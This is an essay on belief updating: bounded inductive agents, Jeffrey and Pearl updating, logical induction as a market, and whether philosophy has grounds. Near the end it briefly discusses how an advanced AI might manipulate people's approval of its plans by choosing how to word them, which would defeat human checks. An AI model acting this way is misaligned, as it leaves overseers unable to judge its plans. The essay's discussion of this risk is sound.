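Earned credibility has a larger role in a related theory of decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that, in each round, chooses from a finite set of options, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a specific reward.

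Their criterion has two parts. The agent must not overestimate, so the average of

estimate − reward

over all rounds so far must end up at or below zero in the long run. The agent also needs a reason to reject a hypothesis. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over these tests, of

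reward received − reward promised.

The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis forever only if this record falls without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets both conditions for every hypothesis in some chosen class.

In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a sure payment of x, which changes from round to round, and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. Its record stays at zero, so after some point the agent's estimate can't be below x. Suppose another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the tests pay 0.5 on average and the record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at or above 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499,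 0.4999 and so on.

So in the long run, the estimate is at least x and at least about 1/2. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. To do that, it must take the payment when x is above 1/2 and the bet when x is below 1/2, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that has 0.8 in its account, promises 0.9 and delivers 0.3 ends up with 0.3. If it keeps promising too much, it goes broke and can no longer win auctions. The agent also pays every hypothesis a small allowance, so that even a broke one eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which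 limits how much the agent can overestimate.

The size of the allowance determines how many rounds a hypothesis needs to save a given amount. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest paying 1/(n × i²) to hypothesis number i in round n. At that rate, the tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save 0.5 from its allowance alone. Replacing n with its square root reduces this to about 660 rounds, but the agent may overestimate by more in the meantime. Like the list of traders, the designer's choice of allowance acts partly as a prior.

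The construction works for any sequence of rewards, including random ones, so it doesn't need a program that generates the judge's verdicts. The account balances are closer to earned credibility than fixed weights are, but they don't measure truth either. A hypothesis whose promises are exactly right pays out as much as it takes in, so its predictions don't make it richer. A hypothesis can keep all its promises while recommending the worst option every time. The agent estimates its rewards but doesn't assign probabilities to sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could imply the coherence that logical inductors have. They conjecture that logical inductors, with some randomness added, could be used to build their kind of agent.

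## The view that the judge is one more trader

A judge in logical induction can accept a sentence, accept its negation or stay silent. None of these options suits a blurred photograph that makes it 70% likely that the man in it is your neighbour. Staying silent would ignore the photograph, and accepting "this is my neighbour" would treat weak evidence as proof. Abram Demski proposes thinking of the judge as a trader, who can push prices hard or gently. His proposal builds on an older theory of uncertain evidence.

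### Evidence that falls short of certainty

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, argues that much everyday evidence is like the photograph. He borrows the example of a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think each about equally likely. After hearing the voice, you are 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something in the sound justified the change, but few people could put it into words. A sentence that described it accurately would be immensely long, and you wouldn't recognise it if somebody else wrote it down. Bayes' rule needs such a sentence, because it works by conditioning on something the reasoner now fully believes, but Jeffrey says that the senses are not "telegraph lines" that deliver one.

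Jeffrey called his position radical probabilism. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, on this view a change of belief can be justified without new certainties, and there is no ideal, unbiased place to start learning from.

Jeffrey's own rule starts from a list of possibilities B₁, B₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. An observation changes their probabilities to q₁, q₂ and so on, and the new probability of any other sentence A is

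P_new(A) = sum of P(A | B_i) × q_i

In Richard Jeffrey's best-known example, which *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) discusses at length, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, but it could be blue or, very improbably, violet. Suppose the observer also has a view about how likely cloth of each colour is to sell.

| Colour | Probability before | Probability after | Chance of a sale, given the colour |
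|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Before the observer looked, the chance of a sale was 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.56. Afterwards it was 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.42. If the observer had become certain of one colour, that colour's q would be 1 and the rule would reduce to ordinary conditioning.

The rule follows from the laws of probability as long as the look doesn't change the chance of a sale given each colour. Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity. If the observer also sees a stain by candlelight, the cloth is less likely to sell whatever its colour, and 0.42 is too high. Rigidity can fail even when the observer becomes certain of the colour. In an example from Jeffrey's *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*, you know that half the green jelly beans in a bag taste of lime and half of mint. You draw a bean and see that it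 is green, but you also see its shade. You know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade, so the probability of mint should now be 2/3. If you had learned from a telegram only that the bean was green, the probability would have stayed at 1/2.

Jeffrey doesn't claim that his rule always applies, and others have found further limits. In *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, Trpin (2019) argues that the rule isn't always safe, even when rigidity holds and the uncertain evidence isn't misleading. *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize* describes cases where someone learns something they can't express and would be irrational to use the rule, and proposes a causal-diagram test for identifying such cases.

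Bayesians have a betting argument against anyone who departs from their rule for updating beliefs. Suppose a woman's probability for H given E is 70%, but she plans to move to only 60% if she learns E. A bookmaker can sell her a $1 bet on H for 70 cents, refundable unless E happens, and buy it back for 60 cents if E happens. With a small side bet on E, the bookmaker profits either way. Demski points out that the bookmaker has to know her plan. The bookmaker can't exploit her this way if she has no plan, for example because she has no idea how she would react to a convincing proof that P = NP.

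Critics ask what rationality still requires if beliefs may change in almost any way. Demski answers that betting arguments still constrain a whole history of beliefs, for example by ruling out a probability that swings back and forth forever. The critics reply that such results depend on logical induction's rules about which traders count, and that the betting arguments themselves add little. Demski grants that he had moved between different versions of radical probabilism, which he values partly as an easier introduction to the ideas behind logical induction. But he rejects the criticism of betting arguments. The logical induction criterion, which is about bets, came first, and the algorithm followed soon after. Without the criterion, he argues, the algorithm's good properties would be a disorganised, unexplained list. A radical probabilist may trust the results of her own further thought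 while refusing a pill that would scramble her beliefs, but the theory doesn't specify which processes deserve this trust.

### Virtual evidence

Jeffrey's rule can give different results when the same observations come in a different order. Suppose Ann and Ben usually go to the same parties. You think it 40% likely that both are at tonight's party, 40% that neither is, 10% that only Ann is and 10% that only Ben is. You glimpse someone who looks like Ben and raise the probability that he is there from 50% to 60%. The rule then raises the probability for Ann from 50% to 56%. Next you glimpse someone who looks like Ann and set the probability for her to 60%, which raises the probability for Ben to about 62%. If the glimpses had come in the opposite order, Ann would have ended at about 62% and Ben at 60%. The second glimpse has less effect because it moves a probability only from 56% to 60%,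 while the first moves one from 50% to 60%.

Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence, published in 1988, avoids this. It describes a glimpse by how much more likely it would be if Ben were there than if he weren't. If the ratio is 3 to 2, you multiply the odds that Ben is there by 1.5, and you do the same for Ann. Both probabilities end at about 66% in either order, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. The evidence is "virtual" because the reasoner needs only the ratio, not a sentence describing the glimpse. But the glimpses must be independent in the relevant way, because two reports from the same witness would count twice.

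*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) points out that Jeffrey's rule starts from how likely each possibility is after the evidence, while virtual evidence starts from how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. Confusing the two methods can change the answer a great deal. *Changing your Mind; Conditioning* includes a well-known problem in which 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Virtual evidence multiplies the 15 to 85 odds that the taxi was blue by 4, which gives a probability of about 41%. Using the witness's 80% as the new probability in Jeffrey's rule would ignore that most taxis are green.

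*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, by Bart Jacobs (2018), suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits correcting existing beliefs and that Pearl's suits improving them. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analyse both rules within one framework. We can turn a result of Jeffrey's rule into virtual evidence by dividing each new probability by the old one. For the candlelit cloth, this gives ratios of 56 to 20 to 3 for green, blue and violet. These ratios are more useful to other people than the probabilities. Someone who began 80% sure that the cloth was violet, with 10% each on green and blue, could apply them to get 56% green, 20% blue and 24% violet.

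### Whether the signal itself is certain

An orthodox Bayesian can reply that a system may be unsure of the cloth's colour but certain of the signal it received. If a camera sends it a string of bits, the system can condition on the sentence "I received this string". The probability of the string given each colour can allow for candlelight, a dirty lens and errors in the cable. If those probabilities for green, blue and violet are in the ratio 56 to 20 to 3, Bayes' rule changes the original probabilities of the colours to exactly 70%, 25% and 5%.

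Defenders of Jeffrey respond that the human nervous system has no clear point at which a signal is certain. The retina sharpens contrasts before it sends anything to the brain, and the optic nerve adds noise. This argument is less convincing for a computer, where bits enter memory at an identifiable place and engineers can guard against errors by repeating calculations. Demski himself says he has not seen Jeffrey explain how a reasoner could do without such a point.

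Demski's stronger answer is about beliefs that change through thinking. When a logical inductor's prices change because its traders have had another day to calculate, there may be no new signal to condition on. The algorithm finds prices that balance the traders' orders, and these become the new beliefs. We could invent the sentence "the prices have moved to these values" and condition on it. But we would have to calculate the new prices before choosing the right likelihoods for that sentence, so Bayes' rule would describe the change without helping us calculate it.

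He adds that a Bayesian needs a hypothesis for every way the signal could go wrong, and loses the usual guarantees if none of the hypotheses is true. This is a practical difficulty for a camera, where the Bayesian reply still holds in principle. The reply is weak for logical uncertainty, because a perfect Bayesian could not be unsure about a digit of pi.

Yablo thinks the usual account of Jeffrey's cases is wrong, because people in these cases do become certain of something. For example, someone taking notes in a noisy lecture hall may be sure that the speaker said either "red" or "led". The notetaker also gets some idea of which it was, and Bayes' rule cannot account for this further information.

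In Yablo's main example, Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. If a sign tells you only this, the chance that both did is 1/3. If you see the coin on the left land heads but can't tell whose it is, the chance is 1/2, because the other coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. If you glimpse a coin showing heads on two occasions, and think it 50% likely that you saw two different coins, the chance is 3/4. Yablo's proposed rule, active conditioning, averages over what you may have observed, which in the last case is one coin twice or each coin once. The rule also partly answers a common complaint about Jeffrey's rule, that it doesn't explain how an observation produces the new probabilities.

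A Bayesian can easily handle the first two cases by conditioning on "the sign said so" or "the left-hand coin landed heads". The third is harder, because the 50% depends on how alike the coins looked and how long you waited between glimpses. Yablo accepts that a Bayesian could include all of this in the evidence, and that nothing is definitively wrong with doing so. But he objects that the resulting sentence would be bafflingly complex and that nobody could see in advance what it implied. His objection seems right for people. A computer can store the exact signal, but it still needs a probability for that signal under each hypothesis.

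*The Value of Uncertain Evidence* uses virtual evidence to extend the result that ordinary evidence never has negative expected value. It argues that this approach demands less of the reasoner than Jeffrey's rule does. But the calculation requires prior probabilities for the possible pieces of virtual evidence, which brings the method closer to the Bayesian reply.

### Settling a bet by buying

In 2025 Demski argued that the market makes the connection between evidence and prediction easier to see. When a judge accepts A, short sellers owe $1 a share and holders collect it. A trader with unlimited money who offers to buy any number of shares in A at $1 has the same effect. Holders can sell their shares for $1, so nobody will sell for less, and short sellers must pay $1 a share to get out of the bet. To reject A, the trader offers to buy "not A" at $1 instead, which is equivalent to selling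 A for nothing.

This also works for groups of sentences. If the rich trader will pay $1 for a share of "A or B", other traders can short that share to it and buy a share each of A and B. They profit from this until A and B together cost at least $1. In the published algorithm, the deductive process does not trade, and its verdicts take effect by ruling out worlds.

A judge with less money would have a weaker effect of the same kind. The two traders in the earlier worked example together ordered 3 − 4p shares at a price of p dollars, which gave a price of 75 cents. Suppose we add a third trader who orders k(1 − p) shares, where a larger k means heavier buying. The orders now balance when

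p = (3 + k) / (4 + k)

The price is 80 cents if k is 1, 95 cents if k is 16 and 99 cents if k is 96. As k grows without limit, the price approaches $1, as if a judge had accepted the sentence. So on Demski's account, a witness and a proof differ only in degree.

Evidence can be soft in two ways. A trader may push the price towards some value between $0 and $1, and it may have only a limited amount to spend. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, draws a similar distinction between the probability of an observation and how far we trust it. Without any trust, we ignore the observation, and with full trust, we accept it irreversibly. In one simple version, with trust α between 0 and 1, learning E changes the probability of A to

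(1 − α) × P(A) + α × P(A | E)

Suppose the cloth is 30% likely to be green. If someone we half trust says it is green, the probability rises to 65%. If a second, independent, half-trusted person says the same, it rises to 82.5%. Jeffrey's rule instead sets the probability to a chosen value, such as 70%, so applying it again with the same value changes nothing. Richardson therefore counts it as a full-trust update, even though it leaves the colour uncertain. A market version of Jeffrey's rule would be a trader who spends without limit to hold green at 70 cents. A half-trusted report is more like a trader who spends a limited amount pushing green towards $1.

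### Collectors, investors and Occam traders

Suppose Alice buys a share at 40 cents and later sells it to Bob for 60. Her purchase was a prediction that the price would rise, and Bob's purchase is evidence that she was right. But her purchase was also evidence that earlier, lower prices were mistaken, and Bob's may also be a prediction that somebody will pay still more. Some readers object that a price is only an offer, and that the decision to accept it is the prediction. This objection hardly weakens Demski's argument, because he goes on to apply it to whole trading rules, such as "buy below 3 cents and sell above 5", which he calls judgements. A judgement can be evidence about other judgements and can itself turn out to be right or wrong.

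Demski distinguishes collectors, who buy what they consider valuable in itself, from investors, who buy to make a profit. For example, a museum that never sells its paintings is a collector, and a dealer is an investor. The deductive process is a pure collector, because it spends money to make the price of a proved sentence $1 and doesn't try to make a profit. A trader connected to a camera could do the same for sentences about what the camera records. Investors need collectors, because if everyone bought only to resell, the price of a share could depend entirely on what traders expected its price to be.

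Many traders lie between the two. Demski's example is the Occam trader, which he names after the principle that simpler explanations are better. It searches for short descriptions of sentences and buys more of a sentence the simpler it is. The trader with $1 to spend in the earlier theorem about simple sentences is one. When the judge later accepts a simple sentence, the Occam trader profits like an investor who predicted well. When a simple sentence is undecidable, the judge never rules on it, and the trader's buying keeps supporting the price. The trader then acts as a weak judge whose only evidence is simplicity. Demski would treat philosophical intuitions similarly, as evidence too fallible to settle a bet.

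He expects that no fully objective test will distinguish collectors from investors. A trader that has bought shares but never sold any may value them for themselves or may be waiting for a better price, and its orders so far could be the same in both cases.

Demski also concludes that calling a judge "ground truth" expresses our own trust in one trader. That trader differs from the others in the market only in having unlimited money, which people outside the market gave it because they especially trusted it. This describes the market correctly, since the market would treat a faulty rain gauge with unlimited money exactly as it treats a good one. But the trust can be well or badly founded. When two independent programs agree on a digit of pi, we have a reason to trust them that doesn't depend on how much money they have. Treating the judge as a trader leaves open which traders deserve unlimited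 money.

### When unlimited wealth is safe

Demski argues that the deductive process can safely have unlimited money because it never reverses its judgments. Otherwise, a trader that can never go broke could distort prices forever and enrich anyone who understood its mistakes. In the earlier worked example, the first trader held 0.45 shares and the second owed 0.45. If the judge accepts the sentence, it can buy the first trader's shares for 45 cents and sell them to the second at the same price. The judge ends up with no shares and no loss, and money has moved from the trader who was wrong to the one who was right.

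If a judge instead kept alternating between $1 and zero, a trader could buy shares for nothing, sell them back for $1 each and repeat this every cycle. It would gain $1 per share each cycle at no risk. An ordinary trader who behaved like this judge would soon run out of money, but the judge never would.

Even one predictable change of mind can cost a judge a lot of money. Suppose a judge buys and sells shares of green at 30 cents today and will do so at 70 cents tomorrow. A trader who expects this can buy a million shares today and sell them tomorrow for a profit of $400,000. If the price doesn't change, the trader can sell the shares back at 30 cents and lose nothing. So a soft judge that is still learning shouldn't have unlimited money, unless nobody can predict how its opinion will change.

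Demski suggests that a trader who enforces a constant limit could be safe. For example, an Occam trader with unlimited money might buy every share of a simple sentence offered at 5 cents or less. If nobody ever settles the sentence, people who sell to this trader at 5 cents can't profit, because they can't buy the shares back for less. But if a second judge with unlimited money rejects the sentence and sells shares for nothing, anyone can buy from the second judge and sell to the first, gaining 5 cents a share without limit. This must happen if both the deductive process and Occam traders have unlimited money, because some simple sentences, such as "1+1=3", are false.

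Even if the Occam trader withdrew its offer whenever the deductive process rejected a sentence, its losses could grow without limit. If a new false sentence appeared every day with a floor of 5 cents, a trader who could recognise such sentences would sell one share, wait for the rejection and then sell a share in the next. It would earn 5 cents each time and never risk more than 95 cents. To prevent this, the floors would have to shrink quickly enough for their total to stay limited. They would also have to be consistent with one another, because a judge that guaranteed 60 cents for both A and "not A" would lose 20 cents on every pair of shares it bought. An Occam trader with a budget of $1 avoids these problems and is enough to give simple sentences some support.

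Demski proposes that it is safe to give unlimited money to traders who are "inexploitable" in a weaker sense than logical induction's. The sense has to be weaker because prices that never change fail logical induction's test, while a trader who enforces a constant price may be harmless. He doesn't define this weaker sense, so it isn't clear which opponents a safe trader must withstand, or which other judges may be in the market at the same time. He also hasn't proved that a market containing such traders would keep a logical inductor's guarantees.

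One natural definition would require the trader's total losses to stay below a fixed limit. This would fit the proof that logical inductors exist, which relies on such a limit for all the other traders in the firm. But we can't count losses until we know what the shares are worth. Suppose a trader with unlimited money has bought a million shares in an undecidable sentence at 5 cents each. If we value the shares at the trader's own price, it has lost nothing, and if we value them at zero, it has lost $50,000. Logical induction deals with this by calculating a trader's net worth in every plausible world, but the judge decides which worlds are plausible. We could choose one trader to decide this and test all the others against its verdicts, but that trader would have the special standing that Demski's account was meant to remove.

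## The objection that intuitions have nothing to answer to

Few people would object to letting the deductive process decide which worlds are plausible in mathematics, but no trader is such an obvious choice for deciding this in philosophy. Demski nevertheless offers logical induction as a model of how philosophy works. On his account, philosophical intuitions are too fallible to settle a bet, and people revise them when they clash with other intuitions or with firmer evidence. A market in philosophy would then contain many weak judges that correct one another, and perhaps no strong one.

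### How intuitions could correct one another

Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth and sharing out his organs. Most people are sure this would be wrong. Many of them are also drawn to the principle that we should always do whatever saves the most lives, which would require the surgeon to kill the sixth patient. Suppose one trader thinks "killing the patient is wrong" is worth 90 cents, and another thinks the principle is worth 60 cents. If the market posted both prices, a third trader could short one share of each, collect $1.50 and owe at most $1, because the two claims can't both be true. The two prices therefore have to fall by 50 cents in total.

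How they divide the fall depends on how strongly each trader backs its opinion. Suppose the first two traders order shares in proportion to the gap between the market price and their preferred price, and the third sells equal numbers of both shares.

| Who trades more heavily | Price of the verdict | Price of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 65 cents | 35 cents |
| The verdict's trader, four times as heavily | 80 cents | 20 cents |
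| The principle's trader, four times as heavily | 50 cents | 50 cents |

The market can also correct a single intuition. If people's judgement of a case swings with the wording, traders will profit from the swings until the price settles. If intuitions of some kind usually fade after long thought, a trader can sell them early, and prices will come to discount them from the start. But traders make these corrections only by comparing prices with other prices. All three rows of the table are coherent, and nothing in the market favours one over the others.

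### The missing proofs

One reader of Demski's essay objected that, while mathematics has proofs, nothing in philosophy seems to ground the market's final conclusions except the intuitions it started with. On this view, people who start with different intuitions seem bound to reach different conclusions, even on questions that ought to have objective answers. The reader's examples were decision theory, metaethics, the philosophy of consciousness and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophical questions are and what makes a method of answering them good).

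Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, shows how hard it can be to find a substitute for proof. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take one box usually leave with far more money. People who take both argue that the money is already in place, so the open box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did. In the discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), an essay on whether AI could do philosophy, one reader was amazed that someone could admit that one-boxers usually end up richer and still take both boxes. Another answered that the puzzle more or less stipulates this, so it can't be decisive. Counting the winnings exactly would not settle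 their disagreement about what the winnings show.

### Reflective equilibrium

Demski's picture resembles a method that philosophers already use. In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences together. We change a rule if it leads to conclusions we can't accept, and we give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we won't change. John Rawls later applied the idea to ethics and called it reflective equilibrium. *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification* (Fanselow 2011) describes the method as working back and forth between intuitions, the principles that systematise them and other background beliefs, revising each until all are consistent.

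For example, philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it, but most people deny that she knows the time. Intuitions like this one led many philosophers to give up the definition. People also sometimes give up an intuition, as when someone who thought it was fine to eat meat decides that their own principles forbid it.

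Rawls counted only some opinions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view admits only considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed and nothing in their circumstances distorts their thinking. In market terms, this restricts which traders may join. The restriction helps against distortions we know about, such as tiredness or self-interest, but two calm and well-informed people can still disagree about the surgeon.

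Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the method relies on verdicts about cases for support they can't provide. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* he imagines a clever friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino. The friend hasn't worked out the odds, but it seems obvious to him that he should play, so he concludes that the winning outcomes must be likely. DiGiovanni thinks philosophers reason like this when they adopt a theory because it delivers the verdict they wanted. The verdict "I should do A" only means that there are decisive reasons for A, so it can't add support beyond those reasons. Verdicts can help us find reasons, but we then have to ask whether those reasons are convincing in themselves.

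Demski's distinction between collectors and investors could accommodate this. The trader who backs the verdict about the surgeon would be an investor, betting that good reasons against killing the patient will turn up, and only traders who back reasons would buy shares for their own sake. This would change the prices in the table, but it wouldn't answer the grounding objection, because people also disagree about which reasons are convincing in themselves. DiGiovanni's own example is the principle that we should prefer A to B if A would certainly have better consequences. Someone who thinks killing the patient is wrong whatever the consequences would not accept this principle without qualification.

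### A judge for the judge

Roderick Chisholm revived an ancient version of this difficulty in 1973 and called it the problem of the criterion. To sort good apples from bad ones, we need a reliable test. But to check that a test is reliable, we have to see whether it picks out the good apples, which requires already knowing which ones are good. A panel of philosophers checking another panel faces the same difficulty.

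Chisholm described three possible answers. We can start from cases we feel sure of and look for a method that fits them. We can start from a method and accept whatever it implies about cases. Or we can be sceptics, who hold that we can't know anything about the cases without a method, or about the method without cases. Chisholm preferred to start from cases, and admitted that this begs the question.

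Garrabrant and colleagues defend the logical induction criterion partly by pointing to how many of the properties on their original list follow from it. They reached something like a reflective equilibrium about mathematical reasoning, even though logical induction seems to start from a method because the criterion comes first and the prices have to meet it.

Mathematics also has this problem to some extent. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2014) describes a paper by Matthew Carlson that starts from the failure of attempts to find a foundation for the basic principles of logic. One such principle is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Any argument for modus ponens would probably have to use it, but logicians have continued their work without a foundation.

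The contrast with philosophy is still large, because mathematicians who choose different principles can agree about what follows from each. Intuitionists, for example, reject the law that every statement is either true or false, but they can check which theorems need it. A proof can therefore settle a bet on "this follows from these axioms by these rules" even among people who would not choose those axioms or rules. Logic can settle some philosophical bets too, such as whether the principle about saving lives implies, given the facts of the case, that the surgeon should kill the patient, but it can't show whether to keep the principle.

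### What lasting disagreement would show

In the discussion of DiGiovanni's essay, the same reader had earlier objected to reflective equilibrium. Because people's intuitions differ, the method seems to imply anti-realism about decision theory, the view that there is no fact about how one ought to choose. The reader considered anti-realism possible but unlikely, and didn't want the method to assume it.

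Whether the method implies anti-realism depends on whether equilibrium makes a belief correct or only reasonable. If an answer is correct because a person would reach it in equilibrium, then two people who reach different equilibria have different correct answers, and there is no fact that holds for both. But if equilibrium only makes a belief reasonable, both people can be reasonable while one of them is wrong. Greek philosophers disagreed about whether matter consists of atoms. There was a fact about this all along, but settling the question took more than two thousand years because nobody had the evidence. Likewise, if two logical inductors disagree forever about the continuum hypothesis, this shows only that neither will receive evidence that makes them agree.

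A mind may also be unable to see a truth. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, gives an example in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). Suppose Solomonoff's prior is mistaken in some way. A machine that uses it for all its reasoning could never discover the mistake, and no argument of ours would persuade it. We would naturally call the machine defective, rather than conclude that the mistake exists only from a human point of view. Dai then asks how we could tell that this reaction is right, since a machine with the opposite opinion could call us defective and might have equally good reasons.

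So the objection doesn't establish anti-realism, but it does show that coherence doesn't guarantee truth, which is a problem for a realist who wants to rely on the market's prices. DiGiovanni says that if we treat our intuitions about cases as predictions of reasons we have yet to find, we need evidence that such predictions tend to succeed. He would take a well-designed study of this seriously, but he has not seen anyone cite a record of successful predictions to defend their verdicts.

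Disagreements can have causes that are easier to deal with. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, notes that some central disputes may arise because the two sides use different methods, which is one reason to study methods. If two people disagree about the surgeon because one distrusts all verdicts about unusual cases, they can argue about whether that distrust is justified. But if they agree about everything except how bad it is to kill, they may have nothing left to argue about.

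### Agreement, with or without facts

One reply is that people's starting points are not so different. Nearly everyone thinks that torturing people for fun is wrong, and markets with similar traders will tend to have similar prices. This similarity explains why we can reason together about ethics, but it is weaker evidence that we are right. People who share an evolutionary history and an upbringing don't form their views independently, and whole societies have approved of slavery. The reply also helps least with the questions that divide us. In the table, traders with identical opinions but different strengths of conviction price the verdict from 50 to 80 cents.

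Anti-realists can accept the objection and deny that it is a problem. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, asks whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. He thinks there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this question, but that we might still care about extending them in our own way, even if we can't say exactly what that way is. He therefore wants AI systems to do philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and calls it "human-like" because it may not be objectively correct. He accepts that different people might endorse different methods. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should do to the question of whose values it should have, and leaves both open.

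On this view, the intuitions of the people concerned are the right judge, and the remaining errors are failures to work out what those intuitions imply. But *Realism and Rationality* argues that anti-realism fits badly with some core interests of the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning. Many people in the movement call themselves anti-realists, but if there is no fact about how one ought to choose, it is hard to see what they hope to discover about Newcomb's problem.

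Others hope that people would agree if they thought for long enough. The "long reflection" is a proposed period in which humanity would work through such questions before doing anything irreversible. Alignment researcher Mark Xu says in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies* that he wants to defer all philosophically confusing questions to this period, and to use AI systems under human control to keep our options open until then.

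The theorems about logical inductors give this hope little support, since two markets can settle permanently on different prices. The result of a long reflection might also depend on who takes part, which arguments they hear first and the rules of debate, which we would need some way to choose. Agreement among groups with very different starting points would be better evidence than agreement among people who began alike. A podcast from the research organisation Forethought discusses looking for such convergence among AI systems built to reason in different ways. It also discusses the danger that people will select against moral conclusions that look weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. The systems would then agree because the same people had shaped them all.

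### Dai's case for metaphilosophy

Dai thinks we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. Solomonoff induction is a rough formal theory of science, and logic and set theory are a formal theory of mathematics. Both are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing comparable. If Demski is right, logical induction might be a first step towards a formal theory of philosophy. The grounding objection suggests that logical induction is incomplete, because such a theory should explain why following its method would lead to the truth, or what else the method is supposed to achieve.

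Dai believes that philosophy makes progress. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* he notes that people once had no concept of probability, then developed expected value, Bayesian updating and Solomonoff's prior, and later found reasons to think that these are wrong or incomplete. This puzzles him, since our ancestors faced no selection pressure to do such work. Perhaps almost any intelligent mind can do philosophy, perhaps the ability evolved as a side effect of something else, or perhaps we were just lucky. If almost any intelligent mind can do it, capable AI systems probably will too, but if we were lucky, they may prove theorems far beyond us and still be unable to do philosophy.

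AI systems can improve quickly at mathematics because a computer can check the proofs. Most answers to philosophical questions can't be verified, as Bentham's Bulldog notes in *Can AI do philosophy?* Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that some AI risks depend on such answers. Treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness, and protecting people from AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy. He thinks we may need to pause AI development for decades to reduce these risks enough. His 2026 interview with Forethought covered whether the leading systems' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

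Carlsmith explains why letting humans settle the hard cases can fail for manipulation. An advanced AI system might foresee that people will approve of a plan if the system describes it one way and reject it if the system describes it another way. Asking them whether they are being manipulated wouldn't settle the matter, because the system has to choose how to word that question too. The system can therefore determine the verdict it is asking for, whereas traders betting on a digit of pi can't change the digit.

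A reader of the same essay worried that AI systems might surpass humans in most fields but remain poor at philosophy. By then it might be too late to stop, unless the systems recognised their weakness and what it implied. The reader thought the systems would probably lack that judgement too, although it might be somewhat easier to instil than philosophical ability.

### Whether the demand is too broad

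The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson of *Direct Inference*) thinks philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. According to the talk abstract *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), he wants philosophers to value precision over profundity, build formal models with testable predictions where they can, and accept constraints from other disciplines. If he is right, AI systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* sets out this argument but says Dai is more likely to be right.

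How quickly mistakes come to light matters more for AI than what we call the subject. An engineer who rejects quantum mechanics will soon build chips that don't work, but someone with a false theory of which beings can suffer may never notice anything wrong. Testable models help where they apply, but we can test a model of the surgeon's case only against our intuitions about it.

Philosophy's lack of a formal theory also has a simple explanation. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* mentions a definition of philosophy as "the study of confusing questions". When people find a good method for some of these questions, as they did in physics and psychology, the questions move to a new field. The rest stay in philosophy, so it will always look as if it lacks a method. This helps explain the contrast with science, but it doesn't help an AI system answer the questions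 that remain.

Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) asks why almost nobody else works on the problem. One reader answered that the concept is "hopelessly broad", since thinking hard enough about anything leads to it. The reader believed that people reason badly without constant feedback from the world, and expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever answered that way. The reader replied that acting in the world had cleared up many confusions, including some about their own values. That is plausible, and such experience may improve someone's judgement in general, but a company's success or failure doesn't show whether a pig's suffering matters as much as a person's.

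Carlsmith's criticism is more limited. He agrees that a good future probably depends on getting many philosophical questions right, but denies that we must answer them now, or even know how we will answer them. He thinks we only need to take the next few steps well. An AI system needs no subtle philosophy to know that people don't want it to kill them or escape their control, and when it is unsure about other things, it can often ask. He makes an exception for mistakes we could not later correct, such as systematic manipulation or bad decisions about how to govern the settlement of space. This seems a reasonable way to narrow Dai's demand, though it requires us to recognise in advance which mistakes are permanent.

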